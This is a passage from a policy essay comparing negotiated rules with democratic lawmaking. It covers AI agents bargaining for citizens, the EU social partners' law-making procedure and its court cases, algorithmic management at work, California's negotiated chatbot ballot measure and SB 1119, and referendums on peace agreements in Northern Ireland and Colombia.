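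Agents could exchange reasons as well as offers, and Krier imagines them deliberating about policy on behalf of citizens. But it is unclear whether an agent may change its position on its user's behalf. Suppose the operators' agent persuades the resident's agent that a looser blackout cap is safe. The resident has not heard the argument and might have seen a flaw in it, yet she would be bound by a change of mind she never had. Her agent could instead stick to what she first told it, but then no argument could change its position. It could also bring the argument back to her, which would preserve the exchange of reasons but use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

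Democracies also negotiate in private. The delegates who drafted the US Constitution in Philadelphia met in secret, but Americans debated the draft publicly before the states ratified it. AI agents could publish their proposed terms with the main arguments for and against them. This would answer much of the objection to private negotiation if people had time to read the terms and the power to reject them.

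### Private deals and rules for everyone

If a truck company pays one resident to use her private road, only the two of them need to agree. A blackout cap is different because everyone on the grid gets the same one. If the agents of 99.9% of a million households accept it, a thousand households have still not agreed. Giving each of them a veto would bring back the holdout problem. If a majority of agents can overrule them, the bargain has become a vote, and its defenders need to show that everyone had an equal say and explain why people should vote through agents that may have misunderstood them.

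Krier accepts much of this. He distinguishes commercial negotiations, which depend on what people will pay, from community decisions, in which everyone should have equal weight regardless of wealth. He calls the initial allocation of rights "a constitutional choice" and leaves changes in it to democratic politics. He also leaves catastrophic dangers, such as engineered pathogens, to the state, because a person who wants to release one is not someone to bargain with. So on his own account, bargaining through AI agents takes place within democratic rules for AI rather than replacing them.

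It can be hard to tell where private dealing ends, because a bargain can affect people who didn't agree to it. In the bargain over the generators, if 950 of the 1,000 neighbours sell their right to quiet, the other 50 will hear the noise too. Lawmakers still have to decide whether those 50 can stop the tests or must accept compensation.

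## European laws written by employers and unions

A private bargain can bind people who took no part in it if the law gives it that effect. In the European Union, employers' organisations and trade unions (the "social partners" in EU law) can write a rule about working conditions, and national governments can then make it binding across the EU without a vote in the European Parliament. Few established procedures come closer to replacing legislation with a bargain between representatives.

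### From consultation to a directive

Articles 154 and 155 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union govern the procedure. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, must consult the social partners before it proposes one on social policy. It first asks them whether the EU should act and in what direction. If it still favours action, it asks them about the content of its proposal. At either stage, they can choose to negotiate with each other for up to nine months, or longer if the Commission agrees.

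If European employers' organisations and unions reach an agreement, they can leave their national members to carry it out, for example through collective agreements. Or they can jointly ask the Commission to propose it to the Council, where ministers from the member states vote. Approval usually takes a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of the states with at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council normally issues a directive, which every member state must put into national law. In practice it accepts or rejects the agreement as a whole. The Parliament only has a right to be informed. The procedure does not cover pay or strikes, because the treaty excludes them from this part of EU law.

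The first agreement to become law this way gave each parent a right to at least three months off work after a birth or adoption. Governments had debated parental leave for over ten years, but Britain vetoed it, according to *Framework agreement on parental leave* from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). A protocol to the Maastricht Treaty then let the other states legislate without Britain. From July to November 1995, the ETUC negotiated for workers with two employers' organisations, UNICE for private companies and CEEP for the public sector. The three organisations' executives ratified the result, so ordinary members had no vote, unlike Hollywood's actors and writers. The Council made the agreement a directive in June 1996.

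The ETUC calls this "bargaining in the shadow of the law". The disagreement point, which is the outcome each side expects if talks fail, is the likely law. Suppose unions want workers to get notice before an employer installs AI monitoring, and employers want to give none. If the talks fail, there is a 50% chance of a law requiring eight weeks' notice and a 50% chance of no law. If both sides value each week equally and neither minds risk, both value failed talks the same as an agreement on four weeks' notice. If each would also give up one week to settle early, both prefer any agreement between three and five weeks to waiting. If the chance of a law falls to zero, employers have no reason to agree to any notice unless the unions have other ways to put pressure on them.

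### UEAPME's challenge

The European Association of Craft and Small and Medium-sized Enterprises (UEAPME) had no seat in the parental leave talks. It said it represented more than 9 million businesses with over 30 million employees (European Voice, 1998). It asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the directive, or at least to exempt smaller businesses from it. Eurofound's *ECJ rejects UEAPME's case against the parental leave Directive* (1998) notes that the case attracted little attention but mattered greatly for the legal standing of such directives.

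In its judgment of 17 June 1998 (T-135/96), the court held that the Commission's duty to consult an organisation does not give that organisation a right to negotiate. The negotiators choose one another. The court also considered what makes their agreement acceptable as law. Ordinary EU legislation draws democratic legitimacy from the Parliament's participation. Where the Parliament takes no part, the court reasoned, the principle of democracy requires the people to participate in another way, here through representative organisations of employers and workers.

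The Commission and the Council must therefore check that the signatories, taken together, are sufficiently representative for what the agreement covers. If they are not, both institutions must refuse to make the agreement law. An organisation that was consulted but took no part in the talks can block the directive if the signatories are not sufficiently representative without its members.

The parental leave agreement applied to every kind of employment, so the signatories had to represent every kind of employer and worker. The court found that they did. UNICE's members included small businesses, and the agreement let states make special arrangements for small firms. UEAPME might have had more small businesses as members than UNICE, but the test was whether the signatories were representative enough without it. The court dismissed the case as inadmissible.

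UEAPME appealed, then dropped the appeal after UNICE agreed to include it in the employers' delegation in future talks. UEAPME may therefore have gained, by suing, some of the influence that the court had refused to give it.

Bargaining formulas take the list of parties as given, so this test fills a gap. The test also depends on the subject of the agreement. An agreement on software that scores call-centre conversations would need signatories who represent call-centre companies and their staff. If the agreement also determined how long customers wait to speak to a human, it would affect people whom neither side represents.

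### Representing interests and representing citizens

The court replaced participation by citizens with participation by employers and workers, and many people are neither. A labour agreement may raise the prices a retired person pays, or make employers slower to hire an unemployed person. Each of these people has one vote in a parliamentary election, like everyone else, but no representative in the social dialogue, where someone who owns a small company and also works for a large one may have two.

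Even most workers have only a distant connection to the negotiators. The ETUC's unions have about 45 million members, some of them outside the EU, and about 200 million people work in the EU, so fewer than one in four EU workers belong to them. Members choose local or national officials, who choose others to go to Brussels. If workers dislike an agreement, there is no European election in which they can vote out the people who signed it.

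The labour lawyer Brian Bercusson thought the court was wrong to compare the social partners with a parliament. In his view, their claim to make rules comes from collective bargaining, where employers and workers regulate a relationship they know first-hand. This is a good reason to let them decide how a worker should give notice of parental leave, but a weaker reason to let them decide matters that mainly burden other people.

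Another defence is that the Council votes on every such directive, and its ministers belong to governments that answer to elected parliaments. This gives the rule some democratic authority, whatever the social partners' claims. But if the ministers' vote were enough, the court would not have needed to require representative signatories. The court treated the vote and the signatories' representativeness as supporting each other, but did not explain how much organised interests can make up for the lack of a vote by the directly elected chamber.

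### The Commission's right to refuse

In 2015 unions and employers in central government agreed on minimum rights for civil servants to receive information and be consulted, for instance about restructuring. They asked for a directive, but in March 2018 the Commission declined to propose one. It argued that each member state was responsible for organising its own central government and that many already had such rules.

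The European Federation of Public Service Unions (EPSU) went to court, arguing that the Commission could check only whether the signatories were representative and the agreement was lawful. If officials could also reject an agreement because they thought it unnecessary, they would be substituting their judgment for that of the social partners.

The Court of Justice ruled against EPSU in September 2021 (C-928/19 P). It held that the social partners are autonomous while they negotiate an agreement, but once they ask for it to become law, the Commission must decide whether a proposal would serve the EU's general interest. The Commission may take political, economic and social considerations into account, and judges review its decision only to a limited extent. The court compared the social partners' request to one from the Parliament or the Council, which can also ask the Commission for a proposal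 but cannot force it to make one.

After this judgment, an agreement between the social partners is clearly a draft. They decide its content, but it becomes law only if public institutions adopt it. This benefits people outside the talks, because the Commission can reject an agreement that suits both signatories at the expense of others.

The judgment has drawbacks, though. The Commission is not directly elected, and its refusal prevented the elected governments in the Council from voting on the civil servants' agreement. The judgment also makes negotiation less attractive. A union may make concessions to reach an agreement that the Commission then shelves, and the employers will still know what the union was willing to concede.

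### Neo-corporatism

The European procedure has older precedents in the member states. In *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (1974), the political scientist Philippe Schmitter defined corporatism as a system in which a limited number of organisations represent interests without competing with one another. Membership is compulsory, and each organisation has an internal hierarchy and represents its own category of people. The state recognises these organisations, or even creates them, and gives each a "deliberate representational monopoly" in exchange for some control over how they choose their leaders and what they demand.

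Schmitter described an ideal type that real countries only approach. He distinguished the corporatism that dictatorships imposed, as in Salazar's Portugal, from the kind that developed in democracies such as Sweden. Political scientists usually call the democratic kind neo-corporatism.

A government that bargains this way offers unions and employers influence over policy, and sometimes extends their agreements to companies that never signed them. In return, it expects moderate demands and leaders who can get their members to keep the deal. In 1982, after the Dutch government threatened to intervene in wages, unions accepted slower wage growth and employers accepted shorter working hours. Dutch unemployment later fell substantially, but many of the new jobs were part-time, and economists disagree about how much the agreement contributed.

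In theory, large organisations should behave better than medium-sized ones. A union that covers one industry can win higher wages and leave everyone else to pay higher prices, but if it covers nearly the whole workforce, its own members pay those prices. The economists Lars Calmfors and John Driffill argued in 1988 that countries therefore do best with either very centralised bargaining or bargaining company by company. Later studies have found this pattern less consistently. The OECD's *Negotiating Our Way Up* (2019) associated bargaining that is coordinated across sectors with higher employment and less wage inequality than fully decentralised bargaining. However, countries with coordinated bargaining also differ in many other ways.

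The same reasoning applies to AI rules. A bank and its staff might agree that AI will not replace any staff but can reject loan applications without human review. This would satisfy both sides but harm applicants. An organisation that represented both bank staff and borrowers would have a reason to object.

This kind of bargaining usually does least to protect people outside the organisations. Permanent employees in large companies are more likely to belong to a union than temporary workers, migrants or people looking for their first job, and a union has most reason to protect those who elect its leaders. The Norwegian political scientist Stein Rokkan summed up the tension with democracy in 1966, when he wrote that "votes count but resources decide". A farmers' association that can stop food deliveries may have more influence on a government than a much larger number of unorganised voters.

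Recognition also doesn't guarantee influence. *Involvement of employer organisations and trade unions in the European Semester* (Kerckhofs, 2026) found that social partners saw only limited involvement in national fiscal plans and in the progress reports for 2025. They reported more substantial involvement in the Commission's fact-finding missions.

The system at European level is much looser than Schmitter's ideal type. Membership is voluntary, and nobody can make employers negotiate. In 1991 Wolfgang Streeck and Schmitter predicted that employers would have little reason to bargain in Brussels, because doing nothing usually suited them. The record since then partly supports them. Agreements on part-time work and fixed-term contracts became directives in the 1990s, but later cross-industry agreements were mostly left for national members to carry out.

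### The 2020 agreement on digitalisation

In June 2020 the ETUC and the main employers' organisations, including BusinessEurope (formerly UNICE), signed a framework agreement on digitalisation. It covers digital skills, surveillance, AI, and when workers may disconnect. On AI, the signatories adopted a "human in control" principle and agreed that systems should be safe, fair and transparent. If an employer uses AI in recruitment, promotion or dismissal, an affected worker can ask for human intervention or contest the decision.

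The signatories gave their national members three years to carry out the agreement in whatever way suited each country, and did not ask the Council to make it law. Spain's main unions and employers included the principle of human control over AI in their 2023 framework for collective bargaining. Elsewhere, much of the early work was translating and publicising the agreement. In a country where nobody had acted on the agreement, a worker in a company without a union could not go to court and demand a human review under it.

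An agreement without legal force has some advantages. Negotiators reached this one before the EU had proposed its AI Act, and national members could adapt it to their own systems. But it works best where unions are already strong, so it is least likely to protect the workers who most need it.

The social partners later tried to negotiate a binding agreement on telework and the right to disconnect, which they planned to submit to the Council as a directive. Those talks collapsed in November 2023. The Commission then started its own consultation, as Article 154 allows.

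| Subject | What the social partners did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Parental leave, 1995 | Agreed and asked for a law | The Council issued a directive |
| Rights of civil servants, 2015 | Agreed and asked for a law | The Commission refused |
| Digitalisation and AI, 2020 | Agreed without asking for a law | National members carried it out unevenly |
| Platform work, 2021 | Gave their views in two consultations | Parliament and Council passed a directive in 2024 |
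| Telework, 2022–2023 | Negotiated but failed to agree | The Commission consulted on a law |

The directive on platform work gives people who get jobs through apps, such as delivery riders, rights to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the deadline for writing it into national law was 2 December 2026. The strongest EU rules on algorithmic management came from an elected parliament and national governments, after employers and unions could not produce rules themselves.

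### Consultations on algorithmic management

Software also manages people in ordinary jobs. Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026) cites a European survey in which 19% of workers said that software monitored their performance, 18% that it allocated their tasks and 10% that it set their hours. Workers managed this way reported more time pressure and stress. This association may arise partly because employers introduce monitoring in jobs that are already demanding.

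Existing law only partly covers these workers. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the AI Act only requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system and to ensure human oversight. Under data protection law, it is disputable which kinds of monitoring are allowed. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) adds that a system can respect everyone's privacy and still set unreasonable targets.

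The Commission began consulting the social partners in December 2025 on a Quality Jobs Act that would cover algorithmic management along with subcontracting, workplace safety and other matters. It received replies from 12 trade unions and 22 employers' organisations, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). A second consultation, on the Act's content, ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026, after which the social partners could have chosen to negotiate. The Commission kept preparing its own proposal, which it would normally have put aside during such talks.

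The two sides disagreed about whether a new law was needed. BusinessEurope (2026) replied, "Quality jobs are a result of competitiveness." Pape reports that it also warned against excessive regulation and measures that could undermine social dialogue. The ETUC wanted binding rules that keep humans in control of employment decisions. In a statement published by industriAll Europe, the ETUC argued that experience had shown non-legislative measures would not bring the change workers urgently need.

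Employers have a point that a detailed law can leave unions and companies less to negotiate. But employers would have less reason to negotiate if they were sure no law was coming. A law could avoid some of this conflict by setting minimum rights and letting the social partners agree on how to apply them in each industry.

Aloisi and De Stefano favour minimum rights of this kind. They also argue that workers need to bargain over a system's design, because a company that consults them shortly before installation has usually made the important choices already. They cite an OECD experiment in three German companies, in which consulting workers improved job quality without reducing productivity gains. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but the result is some evidence that consultation need not make AI less useful.

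The Parliament called for a directive on algorithmic management in December 2025, but it cannot propose one. On 1 December 2026 the Commission had still not published the Act. That day 800 workers rallied outside its headquarters, according to EFBWW, the European federation of building workers' unions. They made demands about subcontracting, labour agencies and inspections, but did not mention AI. If the Act covers all these subjects, negotiators could accept weak rules on algorithms in return for strong ones on subcontracting, much as Hollywood's writers may have put health insurance first.

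Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) gives 15 December as the expected publication date and reports that unions are already asking the Commission to rework the text. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several instruments. The Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on any directive, and member states would need time to write it into national law.

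### What AI users lack

The European procedure depends on organisations with members. A union official can agree to a rule on monitoring because workers have joined the union, pay its costs and can replace its leaders. More than a billion people use AI, but hardly any belong to an organisation that could sign an agreement with a developer for them. Consumer associations come closest. They have expertise and can bring lawsuits, but most users have never joined one, and no association could promise that users would keep to a deal. Users also cannot easily pressure a developer by all giving up its AI at once, as union members can by striking.

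Many of the people an AI system affects do not use it. A tenant may lose a flat because a landlord's software gave her a low score, but an association of the software's users would represent the landlord and not her.

Nobody checks whether an organisation is representative of AI users. For employers' organisations and unions, the EU agency Eurofound studies which ones have members in each industry and country, and the Commission uses these studies to decide whom to consult. Without such a check, a developer could negotiate with whichever group asked for least, or fund a friendly one. Employers have done this with unions, which is why international labour law forbids them to set up workers' organisations that they control.

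Consumers do have some formal representation in Brussels. The European Economic and Social Committee brings together employers, unions and other civil society groups, including consumer organisations. It adopted an opinion on AI and algorithmic management in March (EESC, 2026), but it can only advise. The EU took comments from about a thousand participants for its code of practice on general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the code and AI developers chose whether to sign it, but no one signed on behalf of users.

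The EU has a legislature that can act if talks fail, as it showed with the AI Act and the directive on platform work. A developer has reason to take the threat of a European law seriously because leaving such a large market would be expensive. A small country's parliament can pass the same law, but the developer might withdraw its chatbot, which weakens the bargaining position of users there.

A state could create the missing organisation. Austria requires nearly all employees to belong to a Chamber of Labour, and these members fund it with a small share of their wages and elect its assembly. A similar chamber for people affected by AI could include those who would never join an association, and its elected leaders could negotiate with developers. But AI affects nearly everyone, so the chamber would have almost the same voters as the national parliament, and its supporters would have to explain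 why the chamber should make the rules instead of parliament.

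## Negotiated settlements put to a public vote

A state can let a few organisations negotiate a rule and then ask all its voters whether they accept it. California nearly did this in 2026 with a rule on children's use of chatbots. Northern Ireland, the Republic of Ireland and Colombia have done it with peace agreements, which had far higher stakes but raised some of the same problems.

### California's chatbot measure

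In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have stopped companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), Newsom feared that the bill could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. He instead signed a narrower law, which requires companies to remind children that a chatbot is not human and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

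Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology, sponsored the vetoed bill. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* describes how the group then put much of the same language into a proposed ballot measure. In California, anyone who collects enough signatures can put a proposed law on the ballot.

In December, OpenAI filed a competing measure that largely repeated existing law, according to CalMatters. If voters approved both measures, only the one with more "yes" votes would take effect. For example, if many people voted for both, Common Sense Media's stricter measure could win 55% of the vote and still fail because OpenAI's won 60%. OpenAI's filing therefore considerably worsened Common Sense Media's prospects without a deal.

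On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the text, though the lawyer who had filed OpenAI's earlier measure submitted the text as an amendment to that measure. The non-profit gave up a ban on phones in schools and a ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that it also dropped families' right to sue over the new duties. OpenAI gained a partner that parents trust. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, spoke of the "societal license to be able to operate" in KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*.

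Other advocates who had been lobbying for strong laws alongside Common Sense Media objected that it had negotiated alone. John Bennett, who directs one of these groups, made this complaint in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. In a letter to lawmakers on 4 February, Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) also objected that any later change to the measure would need the support of two thirds of each house of the legislature and would have to further its purposes.

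The second objection is fair, but it applies to nearly every law that Californians pass this way. Under the state constitution, the legislature cannot change such a law without another public vote unless the law itself allows it. The two-thirds clause was therefore looser than the default, and much looser than the seven-eighths clause in Proposition 22, the 2020 measure on gig work that companies such as Uber paid for.

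### Why the sponsors dropped it

The measure needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach the November ballot. The state cleared it for signature gathering on 10 February, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative has Entered Circulation* (2026). Two days later, critics quoted by Fairplay (2026) welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead with it.

The Assembly committee describes the criticism and then the halt, but does not say why the sponsors stopped. The most likely explanation is that they saw a cheaper route through the legislature. In January Common Sense Media had promised to pursue "every avenue, from the legislature to the ballot", and its chief executive, Jim Steyer, told Axios that he would rather lawmakers passed the measure and saved everyone the cost of a campaign. OpenAI had planned to spend at least $10 million to get the measure on the ballot, according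 to a report republished by MEXC.

Opposition probably made that spending seem less worthwhile. But the best-known protest, a coalition letter that EPIC (2026) signed in March, came a month after the halt, so it cannot have caused it. The letter asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure fully, which suggests that the critics thought it might return.

The threat of a ballot fight may have made lawmakers act faster. But they already had reason to act, since Newsom had promised in his veto message to work with them on a new bill.

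### The bargained text and the enacted law

That bill was SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents say ChatGPT coached him before his suicide. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI supported the bill, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 as part of the package described in the Associated Press's *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

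The Assembly committee says the bill built on the ballot measure's framework. Both texts require risk assessments, independent audits and limits on advertising to children, but they differ on several other points.

| | Bargained measure, January | SB 1119 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce the new duties | Only the Attorney General | Families can also sue over crisis referrals, notice to parents, default settings and harmful outputs |
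| Checking age | The company's own technology or a signal from the device | The signal that an existing state law requires |
| Time limits and chatbot memory | Parents can restrict them | Restricted by default, and only a parent can change this |
| Flattery | No specific rule | Companies must take reasonable measures against excessive praise |
| Warning parents | When there is a material risk of severe harm, unless a warning is not in the child's interest | When there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or the company knows the child has self-harmed |
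| Changing the law | Two thirds of each house, and only to further its purposes | A majority of each house |

The negotiated measure defined "severe harm" as significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, so a company would not have had to assess the risk that its chatbot would leave a child depressed but uninjured. Bennett and colleagues considered this a critical gap. Other clauses partly filled it, for instance by requiring reasonable measures against outputs designed to isolate children from their families.

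On most points in the table the law is stricter, but lawmakers made concessions too. The June version of the bill required companies to warn parents within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any covered harm, including severe emotional harm. The final version requires a warning only about self-harm. Buffy Wicks, one of the bill's authors, said they had negotiated "for months with stakeholders", so the legislature also bargained, but with more people. By July ten organisations had registered support for the bill, and eight opposed it, either outright or unless lawmakers amended it. OpenAI was on neither list.

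The same legislature's previous attempt had ended in a veto, and lawmakers may have learned from the merged measure what OpenAI would accept. This case therefore doesn't establish that legislatures write stricter rules than private negotiators do.

If voters had approved the measure first, the two-thirds requirement would not have stopped a law as popular as SB 1119. The bill needed 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly, and it won 39 and 64. The requirement to further the measure's purposes could have been a greater obstacle, because a company could have argued in court that letting families sue contradicts a measure that gives the Attorney General exclusive power to enforce the new duties. Lawmakers might also have felt less need to act on a problem that voters had just dealt with.

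### The Belfast Agreement

In 1998, voters on both sides of the Irish border decided whether to accept a negotiated settlement, the Belfast Agreement. The British and Irish governments and eight Northern Irish parties had reached it on 10 April, after three decades of conflict in which about 3,500 people died. The conflict was between mostly Protestant unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and mostly Catholic nationalists, who wanted it to join the Republic of Ireland.

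An election in 1996 had determined which parties could negotiate. The ten most successful parties received extra seats, which brought in small parties linked to paramilitary groups. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) won a place but walked out in 1997 when Sinn Féin, the political ally of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), joined the talks.

Under the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, unionists and nationalists would govern Northern Ireland together, and it would stay in the United Kingdom unless a majority there voted to leave. The agreement also provided for the early release of paramilitary prisoners. The British government sent the text to every household, and six weeks after the deal, 71.1% of voters in Northern Ireland approved it on a turnout of 81%. In the Republic, where turnout was 56%, 94.4% approved the necessary constitutional changes, which included giving up the territorial claim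 to the North.

Exit polls suggested that nearly all Catholics in Northern Ireland voted yes, but only a little over half of Protestants did. Many unionists hated the prisoner releases. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, could not change the text during the campaign, so he published handwritten pledges, including one that people who used or threatened violence would have no place in the government. Sinn Féin took ministerial posts in 1999, before the IRA gave up any weapons, and some unionists who had relied on the pledges felt cheated.

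The new institutions collapsed several times, once for more than four years. In 2006 the two governments and the parties negotiated changes at St Andrews, including a new way of choosing the first minister. Voters then elected a new assembly, and in 2007 the DUP agreed to govern with Sinn Féin. There was no second referendum to approve the changes. The large-scale violence has not returned.

### Colombia's plebiscite

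Colombia's government and the FARC, its largest guerrilla group, negotiated in Havana for four years to end a war that had killed more than 200,000 people. The opposition, led by the former president Álvaro Uribe, had no seat at the talks. President Juan Manuel Santos did not have to put the agreement to a vote but had promised to, and polls suggested it would pass easily.

On 2 October 2016 voters rejected the agreement by 50.2% to 49.8%, a difference of about 54,000 votes out of nearly 13 million. Turnout was 37%.

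The ceasefire held, and the government collected objections from Uribe and other opponents, took them to the FARC, and signed a revised agreement on 24 November. The new terms required the FARC to declare its assets and use them to compensate victims. They also required judges to specify where people convicted by a special court would serve their sentences, and barred foreign judges from sitting on that court. But FARC leaders who confessed could still avoid prison and stand for office, two of the opponents' main complaints.

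Santos did not risk a second plebiscite. The Senate approved the new text by 75 to 0 and the lower house by 130 to 0, after Uribe's party had left the chamber. Uribe's supporters said that Santos had ignored the voters. The Constitutional Court accepted that Congress could approve the text. It is reasonable to think that an elected legislature may pass a text that voters have never rejected, but that view would be easier to defend if the revision had dealt with the main objections.

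| Vote | Yes | Turnout | Yes, share of those who could vote | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland, 1998 | 71.1% | 81% | about 58% | The parties renegotiated parts in 2006 without a referendum |
| Republic of Ireland, 1998 | 94.4% | 56% | about 53% | The constitution changed in 1999 |
| Colombia, 2016 | 49.8% | 37% | about 18% | Congress approved a revised text |

### What a ratification vote adds

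A public vote gives the people who will live under a settlement a collective veto, including those who had no negotiator. When European employers and unions write a labour law, a retired person has to rely on others to check whether the signatories are representative, whereas in a referendum she can vote no. Because the veto is collective, supporters of the DUP had to live with an agreement that they had voted against.

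The vote can also change the terms before anyone casts a ballot, because negotiators have to agree on something that will pass. Suppose a developer and a families' group are bargaining over a cap on compensation for a chatbot's victims. The developer would accept any cap up to $10 million and the group any cap above $2 million, and they usually split the difference, which gives $6 million. If both know that voters will reject anything below $6 million, the possible deals run from $6 million to $10 million, and splitting the difference gives $8 million.

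Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators can gain in this way from limits on what they can agree to. Robert Putnam developed the idea in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), which treats international talks as two games, one between the negotiators and one between each negotiator and the people at home who must ratify the deal. Putnam also stressed the danger that the need for ratification can prevent any deal. If voters in the example would reject anything below $11 million, the talks could fail even though there were many deals both negotiators could have accepted.

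The pressure a public vote puts on negotiators depends on how they expect people to vote. In Colombia, polls gave negotiators little reason to fear defeat, and opponents won most of their concessions after the vote. Californians put some pressure on OpenAI without voting, because Steyer could point to polls in which voters of every party wanted stronger protections for children.

### Approving the second-worst option

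Voters in a referendum compare the deal with whatever they think will happen if they reject it. Suppose there are four possible outcomes for a chatbot law, and 60 voters out of 100 value them as follows:

| Outcome | Value to each of the 60 |
|---|---|
| Strict duties, and families can sue | 10 |
| Strict duties, and only the state can enforce them | 7 |
| The negotiated deal | 3 |
| No new law | 0 |

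The other 40 want no new law. If rejecting the deal means no new law, the deal passes by 60 to 40. Its sponsors could truthfully say that 60% of voters approved it, even though all 60 would have preferred either of the stricter laws.

Now suppose the legislature might pass the second law in the table if voters reject the deal. If the probability of that is p, rejection is worth 7p to each of the 60. They should vote no if 7p is more than 3, so if p is above about 43%. At 50%, rejection is worth 3.5, and the negotiators would have to improve the deal to get it through.

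A campaign can win without saying anything about the deal, by changing what people believe will happen if they reject it. Santos warned that the FARC was ready to take the war to the cities. Uribe told voters that they could reject the text and get a better one. Uribe's forecast proved more accurate, but voters could not have known this, because it depended on the FARC agreeing to talk again.

In California, the alternative to a deal improved during the year, from the narrow 2025 law and a promise of something more in January to SB 1119 by September. A voter with good reason to accept the bargained measure in January might therefore have had good reason to reject it by September.

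### Several issues in one vote

A settlement usually covers many subjects, and voters have to accept or reject them together. Colombia's agreement covered land reform, drugs, victims, the special court and the FARC's future in politics in 297 pages. Suppose 80% of voters accept each of three parts, and anyone who objects to one part rejects the whole agreement. If no voter objects to more than one part, only 40% vote yes.

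Opponents can exploit this by giving different voters different reasons to vote no. Juan Carlos Vélez, who ran the campaign against the agreement for Uribe's party, told the newspaper *La República* that the campaign had stressed impunity to better-off voters and subsidies to poorer ones, and had aimed to make people angry.

Bundling can also get an unpopular clause passed. Suppose 80 out of 100 voters would gain 6 points from new protections for children and lose 4 from a clause that stops families from suing under them. They would vote for the package because it leaves them 2 points better off, but they would reject the clause on its own. Something like this might have happened in California.

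Letting people vote on each part separately would often destroy the bargain. If Colombians had approved the FARC's disarmament but rejected its guaranteed seats in Congress, the FARC would not have disarmed. OpenAI could similarly say that it accepted audits in exchange for facing fewer lawsuits. This argument is weaker for clauses that nobody made a concession to get, but people who did not see the talks cannot tell which clauses those are.

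Switzerland has a partial remedy. When citizens propose a constitutional amendment, parliament can put a counter-proposal on the same ballot. People can vote yes to both and say which they prefer if both pass. In the earlier example, the 60 voters could approve both the deal and a stricter law that only the state enforces, and say they prefer the law. In California, the measure with more "yes" votes wins, and voters who support both cannot say which they prefer.

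### Choices for a vote on a bargained AI rule

Before a negotiated AI rule can be put to a vote, someone has to decide who can take part. California's measure was meant to protect people who were all too young to vote. Scotland let 16- and 17-year-olds vote in its 2014 independence referendum, and a state could do the same for a rule on chatbots used by teenagers, though younger children would still have no vote.

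Before the campaign starts, the legislature should also decide what happens if voters reject the settlement. It could keep the existing law, impose a stricter temporary rule, or give the parties six months to negotiate again. Colombian voters had no official account of what would follow a "no" vote, so each campaign gave them its own.

A developer that is happy with the existing law gains if a "no" vote preserves it, and would also gain from a high threshold for approval. A 60% requirement would not have stopped either Irish vote, but in a closer contest it would let a minority block the settlement. Colombia required the "yes" side to win more votes than the "no" side and the support of at least 13% of the electorate. The "yes" side easily reached 13% but received fewer votes than the "no" side.

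Requiring a majority in each affected group would protect minorities better. Exit polls suggest that the Belfast Agreement would have passed such a test, but with a small swing among Protestants it would have failed. A state could require a chatbot rule to win majorities among both parents and other voters. It would then have to explain why these two groups deserve a veto and, say, teachers do not.

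Finally, the rule needs a procedure for changing it. Bargainers want their deal to last. Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2017 that the next three governments had to carry out the peace agreement in good faith, which made it harder for President Iván Duque, an opponent of the agreement, to rewrite it. Former guerrillas needed that assurance because they had handed over their weapons. An AI developer has given up much less and can change its product again in a few months, so it needs less assurance.

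California's 2020 privacy law, which voters also approved, lets the legislature amend it by a simple majority if the change furthers the law's purpose. A similar clause for chatbots would have let lawmakers strengthen the rules as new dangers appeared, but weakening them would have required another public vote. OpenAI might not have signed a deal on those terms, because its concessions would have been permanent while the limits on lawsuits might not have lasted a year. A restriction on amendments that expires after two years could be a compromise, and voters could see the expiry date on the ballot.
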